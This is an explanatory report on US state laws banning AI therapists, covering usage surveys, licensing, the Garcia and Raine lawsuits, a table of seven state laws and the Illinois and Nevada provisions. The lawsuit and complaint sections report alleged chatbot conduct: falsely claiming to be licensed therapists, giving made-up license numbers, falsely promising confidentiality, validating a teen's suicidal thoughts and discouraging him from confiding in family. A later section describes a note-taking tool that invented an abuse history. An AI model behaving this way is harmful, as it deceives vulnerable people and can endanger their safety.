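# State Bans on AI Therapists in the United States

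## What is an AI therapist, and why did states begin to regulate it?

An AI therapist is an artificial intelligence system that holds therapy-like conversations with a person without a licensed human conducting them. In 2025 Nevada and Illinois made it illegal to offer such a system to the public as therapy, and more states followed in 2026. These laws are practice bans, which forbid delivering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. A licensed professional is someone a state has authorized to practice therapy, such as a psychologist, clinical social worker or counselor. American states have long regulated therapy by regulating therapists, but millions of people now talk about their anxiety, grief or suicidal thoughts with software instead, and it is unclear how the older rules apply to it.

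### Three kinds of product

People have these conversations on products that companies built for quite different purposes. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are designed to discuss any subject, so the same person may use one to write a cover letter and to get help during a panic attack.

A therapy app is a product built or sold to treat or improve mental health through conversation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in psychotherapy, describes one such app, Wysa, as a mix of mindfulness exercises and cognitive behavioral therapy, a standard treatment that tries to change harmful patterns of thought and, through them, behavior. Another app, Woebot, launched in 2017 and used scripted responses. Its consumer app served roughly 1.5 million people before it shut down in 2025. The committee attributes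 the shutdown to difficulties with federal marketing authorization and to competition from general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT.

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or character over continuing conversations. Character.AI, the best known, lets users write characters, including therapists, and publish them for other people to talk to. Lost Coast Outpost's *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (2026), a republished CalMatters report, describes a character named "Psychologist" that offers advice and reassurance and includes italicized notes about its expression softening. The character carries a disclaimer, in smaller type, that users should treat everything it says as fiction.

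A user could have nearly the same conversation on all three. The products differ mostly in what their makers say they are selling, and that matters a good deal when a legislature tries to write a rule.

### How many people use them, and why

In surveys, about one in six to one in four US adults say they have used AI for their mental health. KFF (2026), a health policy organization, found that 16% had sought mental health information from AI in the past year. The polling firm SSRS (2026) conducted that survey of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, cites a 2025 study in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 adults had used language models "for mental health purposes". This broader wording probably explains part of the gap.

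Using chatbots for emotional support is a narrower category, and younger people report doing it more. One in five adults under 30 do so, according to the Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among teenagers the figure is 12%, according to another Pew survey reported in Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

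Emotional support seems to be a minority use of chatbots, though they are so widely used that this is still a great many people. In Pew's survey, 57% of teenagers used AI to search for information, while 12% used it for support. These numbers do not fit well with a finding, repeated by Lost Coast Outpost, that companionship and "therapy" have been the top use of chatbots for two years. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei told a House committee that AI companies' own reports also show less emotional use of general-purpose chatbots, but cautioned that such reports may miss some mental health use (Wei, 2025).

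Some of them have few alternatives. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in 2024 that about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas short of mental health professionals. A 2021 study that the California committee cites found that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and scarce services. Many therapists do not take insurance, which the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes to a payment system that discourages it. But in KFF's poll, most people who asked AI about their health wanted a quick answer, and about one in five gave affordability or access as a major reason.

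In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of those under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness, even though this age group is the most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots.

### How states license therapists

Each state runs its own licensing system, but they all work similarly. A candidate earns a graduate degree, works under supervision for a period and passes examinations. A licensing board, a state agency for one profession or a group of them, then issues the license. In California, for example, the Board of Psychology licenses psychologists, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and professional clinical counselors.

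The license restricts both a title and a practice. A protected title is a name that only license holders may use. In California, for example, nobody else may present themselves as a psychologist. The law also reserves certain work, called a protected practice, for license holders, whatever title a person uses. A "life coach" who tries to treat clients for depression does not use the protected title but may well be practicing without a license.

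The line between therapy that requires a license and ordinary support has always been unclear, because people comfort and advise one another all the time. States do not want to license priests or friends. California's bill, SB 903, is typical in exempting religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be psychotherapy.

A licensed therapist must keep what a client says confidential, with exceptions such as suspected child abuse or a serious threat to someone's life. If the therapist breaches confidentiality or treats the client badly in some other way, the client can complain to the board, which can investigate and then suspend or revoke the license. The client can also sue for malpractice. To win, the client must show that the therapist fell below the standard of care expected of a competent practitioner, and that this caused harm.

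Software fits this scheme badly. It cannot earn a degree or hold a license, so a licensing board has nothing to revoke. Malpractice law has no settled standard of care for a chatbot. Health privacy law mostly binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and a company that offers a consumer chatbot is often none of these. Rules on professional titles are also hard to apply. When a character on a companion platform claims to be a psychologist, an anonymous user may have created the character, and the model may have generated the claim without anyone having typed it.

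It is less clear whether a company whose chatbot counsels people is practicing therapy without a license. In a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), worried that chatbots might be escaping licensing law because they are not human. Evans wrote that there was a "compelling legal argument" for applying the same prohibitions to them. But the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which opposed parts of SB 903, argued that existing licensing statutes already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI, so a new ban would be duplicative and might have unintended effects.

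The California committee's analysis includes both positions, which are closer than they look. The hospitals' reading is plausible when a company advertises "therapy" from a bot, because a corporation is a legal person and can break a licensing law. It helps much less when a user starts talking about wanting to die with a general-purpose chatbot that never offered therapy. In that case, the company can argue that it supplied something more like a self-help book or a friend.

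California had already extended the title protections of health professionals to the advertising and functionality of AI systems in a 2025 statute, AB 489. This is a representation ban, a law that only forbids presenting an AI as a qualified professional. It does not settle whether the AI may do the same work under another name.

### The warnings to federal regulators

The APA appealed to federal regulators before it had much success in the states. In its December 2024 letter, it expressed "grave concerns" about entertainment chatbots that pose as companions or therapists. It also asked the FTC to investigate Character.AI and other makers for deceptive practices, as Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. In February 2025 Evans repeated the warning in person to an FTC panel. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the Salt Lake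 Tribune (2025), the argument was that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, because they reinforce what a user already thinks when a therapist would often challenge it.

In 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint with the FTC and with the attorney general and therapist licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. It accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar tool for making characters, of enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine. Its evidence included characters that impersonated licensed therapists, gave made-up license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Licensing exists to protect patients from several of these deceptions. Pennsylvania has since sued Character.AI.

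Federal agencies moved slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had said in 2022 that it would use "enforcement discretion" over software meant to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions because it considered such software lower risk. By August 2025, the FDA had taken no action against any mental health chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025). In September, the FTC opened an inquiry into how seven chatbot companies protect children. That month, the APA's Mitch Prinstein told the Senate that children must not become the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment" (Prinstein, 2025).

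State legislators cited the federal delay as a reason to act. In *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado told Chatlani that the states "have had no choice but to fill in that gap". Chatlani also reports a review by the Harvard psychiatrist John Shumate and colleagues, who found 143 state bills related to AI and mental health between January 2022 and May 2025. By then, 11 states had enacted 20 laws that the reviewers judged meaningful and explicit.

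The professions that warned about AI therapists could also lose work to them. Associations of psychologists, therapists and counselors back SB 903, as does a health workers' union, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that supporters want the bill partly to protect licensed professionals from displacement. That does not make the warnings wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence of harm from independent sources.

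### The lawsuits over deaths

Much of the public evidence came from grieving parents. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the suit alleged that a chatbot modeled on a "Game of Thrones" character encouraged him to take his own life after their conversations had become sexual. The case also involved licensing, because Garcia alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.

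Since malpractice law offered no clear route, Garcia relied largely on product liability law, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerously defective product even if nobody was careless. Character.AI answered that it provided a service rather than a product. The court sided with Garcia on that point because the harms in the complaint stemmed from alleged defects in the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The judge let most of the claims proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

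No later ruling did either. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege, according to a summary by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), that over months of conversation ChatGPT fostered a psychological dependence in Adam, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him specific instructions. Their claims are wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and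 deceptive business practices.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. In it, OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. Both sides' accounts of the transcript could be accurate, since the chatbot could have urged Adam to seek help in some messages and done what his parents allege in others. A court would have to decide whether those other messages caused his death.

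It has not got there yet. In January 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI for joint handling; the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would spare the company the stricter rules for products. That may be a sound defense to a product claim, but it fits a little awkwardly with the view that licensing law does not apply, since states regulate services of this kind through licensing.

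Illinois's governor signed the state's ban on August 4, 2025, three weeks before the Raines filed their lawsuit, and Nevada had acted even earlier. *Raine* could therefore influence only later laws, although *Garcia* and the APA's warnings were public by the time Illinois acted. Neither death involved a therapy app. Setzer was using a companion chatbot and Raine a general-purpose one, whereas the Illinois and Nevada bans focus on the offering of therapy.

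## How many states have banned AI therapists, and what are the fines?

By December 2026, six states had enacted a practice ban: Nevada, Illinois, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island. Tennessee had enacted a representation ban, which brings the total to seven if included. Nevada's law has the highest confirmed fine of the seven, at up to $15,000 per violation.

In August 2026, one report gave different figures, with four states and fines of up to $15,000 a day. Four was a defensible count for about two weeks that summer, if Rhode Island's ban had not yet taken effect. The daily rate is harder to defend, because it matches a New York law on companion chatbots and none of the therapy bans with a confirmed penalty sets a daily fine.

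### The seven laws

Nevada acted first. Its governor signed AB 406 on June 5, 2025, according to Lopopolo's Quartz article *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (2026). Illinois followed when its bill became law on August 1, 2025, according to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025), though some accounts give August 4.

No other state followed for eight months, and then five did between April 1 and June 22, 2026. Most of the dates for those five come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which draws on a mid-year report by the Transparency Coalition, which tracks state AI legislation.

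| State | Bill | Signed or enacted | In force | Type of ban | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AB 406 | June 5, 2025 | July 1, 2025 | Practice | $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
| Illinois | HB 1806 | August 1, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | Practice | $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Tennessee | SB 1580 | April 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | Representation | $5,000 per violation | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |
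| Maine | LD 2082 | April 13, 2026 | July 29, 2026 | Practice | $10,000 per intentional violation | Attorney general; licensing boards |
| Colorado | HB26-1195 | June 3, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | Practice | Not confirmed | Licensing authorities, for professionals |
| Vermont | Not confirmed | June 17, 2026 | June 17, 2026 | Practice | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Rhode Island | S 2197 | June 22, 2026 | June 22, 2026 or January 1, 2027 | Practice | No dollar amount | Not confirmed |

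The two 2025 laws each set their own penalties. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $15,000 for AI companies and for unlicensed people who claim to be qualified therapists. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can sue to collect it. Licensed professionals who misuse AI with patients face discipline from their licensing board instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows the licensing department to fine any person or company, whether or not they are licensed, up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The department must base the amount on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

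Tennessee's law, which the state health department lists as Public Chapter 647, is less than a page long. A company that breaks it commits an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection statute and faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Healthcare Law Insights. Private individuals can also sue, which LexBlog (2026) says is why such a short law could have significant consequences.

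Maine also relies on an older consumer law, the Unfair Trade Practices Act. The law firm Orrick notes that breaching the therapy ban may violate that act and may also lead to discipline by a licensing board. Under the act's penalty provision, the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 5, §209. Injunction; Procedures*, the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each violation, but must prove that the conduct was intentional and that it was unfair or deceptive. A court could therefore order a company that broke the ban by mistake to stop without fining it.

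Sources differ slightly on when Maine's ban began. Orrick gives July 14, but MHA (2026), the state's hospital association, gives July 29 as the effective date for all of that session's non-emergency laws, and Becker's Behavioral Health gives the same date for the ban. The governor signed the ban on April 13, according to the legislature's record, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

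Colorado's penalty is less clear. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* adds to the list of prohibited conduct for therapists in the state's licensing statute. The obvious sanction for a licensed therapist is professional discipline, which would have little effect on a software company with no license to lose. No maximum fine for companies has been confirmed in Colorado or Vermont.

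Rhode Island's ban sets no dollar amount for fines, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey of statutes that the maker of a wellness app published in October. Moen writes that the ban took effect on its enactment, June 22, 2026, but Becker's Behavioral Health gives the start date as January 1, 2027.

The most likely explanation for this conflict is that Rhode Island passed two chatbot laws in 2026 with almost the same number. S 2197 is the therapy ban, and S 2195 regulates companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists S 2195 among the laws that take effect in 2027, and someone may well have attached that date to the therapy ban. Moen's survey is a secondary source from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, but it cites the session law by chapter, so its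 date seems somewhat more likely to be right. All six practice bans are already in force if Moen's date is correct; otherwise five are, and Rhode Island's takes effect in January.

### Why the counts differ

Counts differ mostly because writers define a ban differently. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists the same seven states as the table above. The count is six if Tennessee is excluded, because companies there can keep running their chatbots if they don't advertise them as qualified mental health professionals or as able to act as such.

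The lists of seven include Tennessee but leave out other representation bans. Nebraska enacted one on April 14, 2026, as part of LB 525, a general law on conversational AI. According to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, the law forbids a service to represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. California's AB 489, from 2025, also limits what an AI may claim to be. The lists presumably omit both because their compilers sorted laws by main subject rather than by what each one forbids. That is a reasonable way to make a list, but the total is not a count of bans.

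A broader definition adds more states. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, count at least eight state laws that deal only with chatbots built for mental health care or presented as able to provide it. They include Utah, which has a disclosure law, and Delaware, which neither Ruder nor Moen lists. Because they group these laws by their limits on what a chatbot may claim, Delaware's inclusion does not show that it has a practice ban. They omit Colorado's therapy law, although they discuss a separate Colorado law on companion chatbots.

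Some lists are incomplete. Moen counts only four practice bans, in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. Maine and Colorado are missing, probably because Moen left out any law that could not be read on an official source. Lopopolo's article, which Quartz updated on July 30, 2026, describes outright bans only in Illinois and Nevada. Vermont's ban had been in force for six weeks by then, and Maine's had taken effect the day before.

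Bills that never became law cause further confusion. Missouri legislators put a ban on therapy chatbots into a broad health care bill, HB 2372, with a $10,000 penalty for a first violation and enforcement by the attorney general. In the spring of 2026, Enterprise DNA, a technology vendor's blog, reported that the measure had passed. But Missouri is missing from every later list: Becker's Behavioral Health's in July, Tobey and colleagues' in September, Moen's in October and Ruder's in November. Each list has or may have gaps, but it is much more likely that the provision never became law than that all four missed the same state.

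California came closer with SB 903, which was waiting for a vote in the Assembly's fiscal committee in early August, when Lost Coast Outpost republished CalMatters' report on it. The bill was later vetoed, according to Moen. Ruder's November list has the same states as the July one, so there seem to have been no new bans in the second half of the year. This is not surprising, since most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer.

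### Two ways to reach four

The August report's figure of four could have come from counting the practice bans then in force. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's dates, bans in Nevada, Illinois, Vermont and Maine were in force from July 29, when Maine's began, through August 11, the day before Colorado's began. If Moen is correct about Rhode Island, there were five bans in force during that period.

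Another possibility is that a writer took the number four from Lopopolo's article and mistook all four laws for bans. The article refers to four states with a "designated chatbot law", which, judging from the context, are Illinois, Nevada, Utah and New York. Only Illinois and Nevada ban AI therapists. Utah allows mental health chatbots that follow rules on disclosure and data, and New York allows companion chatbots that have a crisis protocol.

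Both explanations are inferences, but the second is somewhat more persuasive because it accounts for the fine as well as the number of states. Lopopolo's four states include New York, whose attorney general can fine a company $15,000 a day. The first explanation, which counts the practice bans in force in early August, doesn't account for the fine because none of those four bans is known to carry a daily one.

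However, sources that give the same total can be counting different states. Moen also counts four practice bans, but includes Rhode Island where the August count would have Maine. Enterprise DNA also wrote of four states, meaning Maine, Nebraska, Missouri and Maryland. Maryland's law is mainly about companies that use AI to set prices and wages, but it includes a provision on AI and behavioral health care.

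### Where the $15,000 a day comes from

Nevada and New York both have a $15,000 chatbot fine, but Nevada's is for each violation of its AI therapy ban, while New York's is for each day a company breaks its companion chatbot law, as Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* also reports. The two figures appear a few paragraphs apart in Lopopolo's article and are easy to mix up.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada without saying that both were per violation. A reader who later learned of New York's daily rate could have assumed that Nevada's fine was also per day.

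Rhode Island's S 2195, a companion chatbot law, reportedly has a daily fine as well. Like New York's law, it requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and refer the user to help. Of the twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compare, only these two have no extra protections for minors. Rhode Island's legislators may have used New York's law as a model, which would explain a similar penalty. But S 2195 is separate from the state's therapy ban, S 2197, so any daily fine under S 2195 does not apply to violations of the ban.

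No therapy ban is known to carry a daily fine. The Nevada and Illinois statutes set a maximum fine per violation, with no daily rate. Tennessee's and Maine's penalties are also per violation, and Rhode Island's ban states no amount. The penalties in Colorado and Vermont are unconfirmed. Either state could have a daily fine, though that would be unusual given the other laws.

Utah's disclosure law has the smallest fines of the lighter laws. According to Lopopolo, the state's consumer protection division can impose up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can impose up to $5,000.

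### What an app could owe after 30 days

A daily fine can be harsher or more lenient than a fine per violation, depending on how many violations there are. Neither Nevada nor Illinois defines what counts as one violation.

Suppose a company offers an AI therapist in one state for 30 days, and 1,000 users each have ten conversations with it, for a total of 10,000 conversations. Under a fine of $15,000 a day, the company could owe at most 30 × $15,000, or $450,000, regardless of how many users it had.

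Under a per-violation rule, the maximum is the fine multiplied by the number of violations:

| What counts as one violation | Violations in 30 days | Maximum in Nevada | Maximum in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the app at all | 1 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Each day on offer | 30 | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| Each user | 1,000 | $15 million | $10 million |
| Each conversation | 10,000 | $150 million | $100 million |

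In Nevada, the company could be fined $15,000 or $150 million for the same conduct. A small app company might treat $15,000 as a business expense, but $150 million would bankrupt most companies of that size. Nevada's penalty exceeds a $15,000 daily fine once there is more than one violation a day. Illinois fines less per violation, so the company would need more than 45 violations in the 30 days to owe more than it would under the daily fine.

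The wording of the statutes gives some support to several of these readings. Nevada forbids a company to make a therapy system available "for use by a person in this State". A defense lawyer would say that the company did this once, when it launched the app, but the state could answer that it did so again for each person who signed up. Nevada also forbids "any representation or statement" that the system can provide professional care, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a therapist in every conversation might commit a violation each time. Even on the narrowest reading, a company that both advertises and offers an AI therapist has probably broken two prohibitions, for a maximum fine of $30,000.

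In Illinois, a company may not "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Offering an app to the public looks like one continuing act, whereas providing therapy is more naturally counted by the session, as when a human therapist bills for an hour. Many regulatory statutes treat each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, but neither of these two has a clause that does so.

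The largest totals are unlikely in practice. Illinois's department must weigh the harm and the circumstances, so it would struggle to justify a $100 million fine over an app that had hurt nobody. Nevada's statute sets a $15,000 ceiling but doesn't require similar weighing, so the total would depend more on what the division sought and what a court would accept.

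## What do the Illinois and Nevada laws forbid?

Illinois and Nevada both forbid companies to offer the public an AI therapist, and both restrict how licensed therapists use AI in their own practices. The Illinois ban covers anyone, including unlicensed humans, who offers therapy not conducted by a licensed professional. Nevada's ban applies to companies that program an AI to do a therapist's work or claim that it can. Nevada also restricts therapists' use of AI more than Illinois does and has separate rules for public schools.

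### The Illinois ban on unlicensed therapy

The main prohibition in Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) is section 20(a). It bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it.

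The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Diagnosis and treatment are clinical, but many other services, including exercise classes, can improve mental health. The definition is broad enough to matter even to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) advises companies that sell health coaching to confirm that their coaches' work doesn't count as therapy.

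The prohibition in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) originally reserved therapy for licensed professionals without mentioning AI. Legislators added the words about AI later. Because those words begin with "including", they give an example of forbidden conduct and do not limit the ban, so a company probably could not escape it by running its software offline on a user's phone. NASW-IL, the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, promoted the bill partly to stop unlicensed people, and clinicians who had lost their licenses, from offering therapy.

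A licensed professional under the act must hold an Illinois license, so a psychologist licensed only in Indiana does not seem to qualify to treat someone in Illinois by video. The category includes psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists, advanced practice psychiatric nurses, some addiction counselors, and any other professional the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

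That exclusion is odd, because psychiatrists are physicians and some of them provide psychotherapy. The original bill counted physicians as licensed professionals, but a House committee amendment removed them. If legislators wanted to spare doctors the act's limits on AI, the amendment worked, since those limits apply only to licensed professionals. But read literally, section 20(a) now forbids psychiatrists to provide therapy at all, even without AI. A court would almost certainly reject that reading. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a psychiatrist who gave patients a chatbot to talk to. Neither a licensed professional nor any other human would be conducting those conversations, so the ban probably applies.

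The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and some self-help materials. To be exempt, religious counseling must come from clergy or other religious leaders, be explicitly faith-based and not claim to be clinical care. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use, which presumably rules out software. Self-help materials and educational resources are exempt if they are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy.

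The act does not define self-help materials, which causes much of the uncertainty about which consumer products it covers. The bill's House sponsor, Bob Morgan, said people in Illinois would still have "therapeutic relaxation and calming apps". His statement appears in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from IDFPR, the licensing department that enforces the act.

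### What Illinois therapists may not let AI do

Section 20(b) restricts licensed professionals. They may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

Only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans has an exception for human review. A therapist may correct and then use a plan that AI drafted. But a therapist may not let AI detect a client's emotions, even if the therapist reviews the results. A House committee added the rule on emotions six weeks after Morgan filed the bill, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record.

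The act does not explain what counts as detecting an emotion. Software that infers depression from the sound of a client's voice clearly does so. A note-taking tool that writes down a client's statement "I felt panicky all week" only records an emotion the client has identified. If the tool adds "client appeared anxious" without anyone having said so, it has probably detected an emotion, and a therapist might not notice whether the tool had recorded the emotion or inferred it.

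The act defines therapeutic communication as a spoken, written or nonverbal interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioral health concern. Examples in the act include giving guidance, reflecting a client's thoughts back to them, and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The ban on offering therapy to the public does not use this term, so the limit to clinical or professional settings applies only to the rules for therapists.

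The act applies these rules only to licensed professionals, but summaries often merge them with the ban in section 20(a). Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight* describes a law that prohibits AI tools from making independent therapeutic decisions, interacting directly with patients or detecting emotions, as if this applied to every AI tool in the state. The IDFPR release describes a ban on "anyone" using AI for therapeutic decision-making. A companion chatbot that guesses its user's mood does not break the rule on emotions if no therapist is involved. To penalize its maker, the state would have to show that the company was offering therapy.

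The headline's phrase "without clinician oversight" could also mislead by suggesting that oversight would make an AI therapist legal. If a company hired an Illinois psychologist to supervise its chatbot and read every transcript, the psychologist would still be letting AI interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which the act forbids without exception. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* advises developers not to market a product as therapy unless they intend it only for use under a licensed professional's supervision. That advice is reasonable for the maker of a note-taking tool, but supervision does not make it legal for a chatbot to treat clients.

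### Permitted tasks and written consent

Illinois therapists may use AI for what the act calls administrative support and supplementary support, but they remain fully responsible for the system's interactions, outputs and use of data.

Administrative support includes scheduling, appointment reminders, billing, insurance claims and drafts of messages about logistics. The definition covers only tasks that "do not involve communication", although reminders are communication. The original bill had one category for all support tasks and excluded only therapeutic communication. A committee amendment split that category in two and left the word "therapeutic" out of the definition of administrative support. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the listed examples are probably a better guide to what the legislature meant.

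Supplementary support is other work that helps a professional deliver therapy but doesn't involve therapeutic communication. It includes keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside resources or referrals, and analyzing anonymized data to track clients' progress, subject to a professional's review.

The act requires consent when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the practice records or transcribes the session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that the practice will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and can later withdraw consent. Closing a pop-up does not count as consent, nor does accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters. Orrick calls this a "stand-alone" consent.

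The law's text does not require therapists to get informed consent for every permitted use of AI, such as appointment reminders, though Becker's Hospital Review implies that it does. A careful practice might ask every client anyway, since giving everyone one form is easier than deciding each time whether the rule applies.

The act also makes therapy records and communications between clients and licensed professionals confidential under an existing Illinois statute on mental health confidentiality. This protects a transcript in a therapist's files, but not a conversation between a person and a chatbot with no licensed professional involved.

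### One therapist's week in Illinois

Suppose a clinical social worker in Chicago uses AI for four jobs in one week.

Using an AI system to book appointments and send reminders is administrative support and needs no consent. If a social worker's client replies to a reminder, "I can't come, I can't get out of bed," the system can offer another time. But if the social worker has set it up to respond with comfort and advice about low mood, it is probably engaging in therapeutic communication, which would mean the social worker is breaking the law.

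If a social worker records a session and uses AI to turn the recording into notes, the practice needs the client's written consent before the session. The consent rule does not seem to apply if the social worker instead dictates a summary after the client has left, because the session itself was not recorded. The social worker is responsible for errors in the notes either way.

On Thursday, AI drafts a treatment plan from those notes. It suggests eight sessions of exposure therapy, in which the client gradually faces a feared situation. The social worker decides this is too fast, changes the plan and approves it. This is lawful, but giving the client the draft without reading it first would not be, even if the draft were excellent.

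Over the weekend, the AI messages clients to ask how they are coping and suggests breathing exercises to those who are struggling. This is direct therapeutic communication, so the act forbids it even if every client has consented and the social worker reads all the messages on Monday. The social worker could probably edit and personally send messages drafted by the AI, because the AI would not interact with clients directly.

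The same weekend system might detect that a client sounds suicidal and alert the social worker. The Illinois act's ban on detecting mental states seems to cover even this simple alert. The National Law Review warns that the act poses problems for AI agents that recognize a user's mental state and act on it, for example by contacting emergency services. New York, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking. Illinois legislators may not have intended to forbid a therapist's software from doing the same, but the act has no exception for emergencies.

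### What Nevada's AB 406 forbids

Nevada's law has separate rules for AI companies, licensed providers and public schools. For companies, it combines a representation ban with a practice ban.

Under the final text from the Nevada Legislature, a company that operates or provides an AI system may not state or imply that the system can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, that users can get such care by talking to it, or that the system or any avatar or feature of it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist, doctor or anything similar. The company is responsible for its own statements, and for the system's statements if it knowingly causes or programs the system to make them.

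Nevada's practice ban forbids companies to make available in the state an AI "specifically programmed" to provide a service or experience that would count as professional care if a human provided it. A company can break this rule even if it advertises nothing. Professional care here means services to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illnesses or emotional or behavioral disorders. The Illinois definition is somewhat broader because it also includes services that only improve someone's mental health.

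Nevada's exception for self-help is worded differently from the one in Illinois. It protects advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care, but it does not clearly protect the products themselves. A company that honestly advertised a self-help app could still violate the law if it had programmed the app to do a therapist's work.

Licensed providers in Nevada may not use AI in connection with direct patient care, except for administrative support such as scheduling, billing, managing records, analyzing operational data and organizing session notes. When they use AI for these tasks, providers must follow federal and state privacy law and independently check the accuracy of anything it produces for billing or session notes.

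Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers illustrated that duty with an example, recorded in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025). A clinician had entered a single sentence into an AI note-taking product, saying that a client had talked about their father. The product wrote notes describing abuse by the father, which the client had never mentioned. An invented history of abuse could affect a client's later treatment, or even a custody case, so the duty seems worth the few minutes it takes.

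An earlier version of Nevada's bill, the first reprint, would have required providers to check everything AI produced for any administrative task. Senator Robin Titus, a family doctor, objected that this would cover schedules and other routine reports, and called it an overreach. The final law limits the requirement to billing and session notes.

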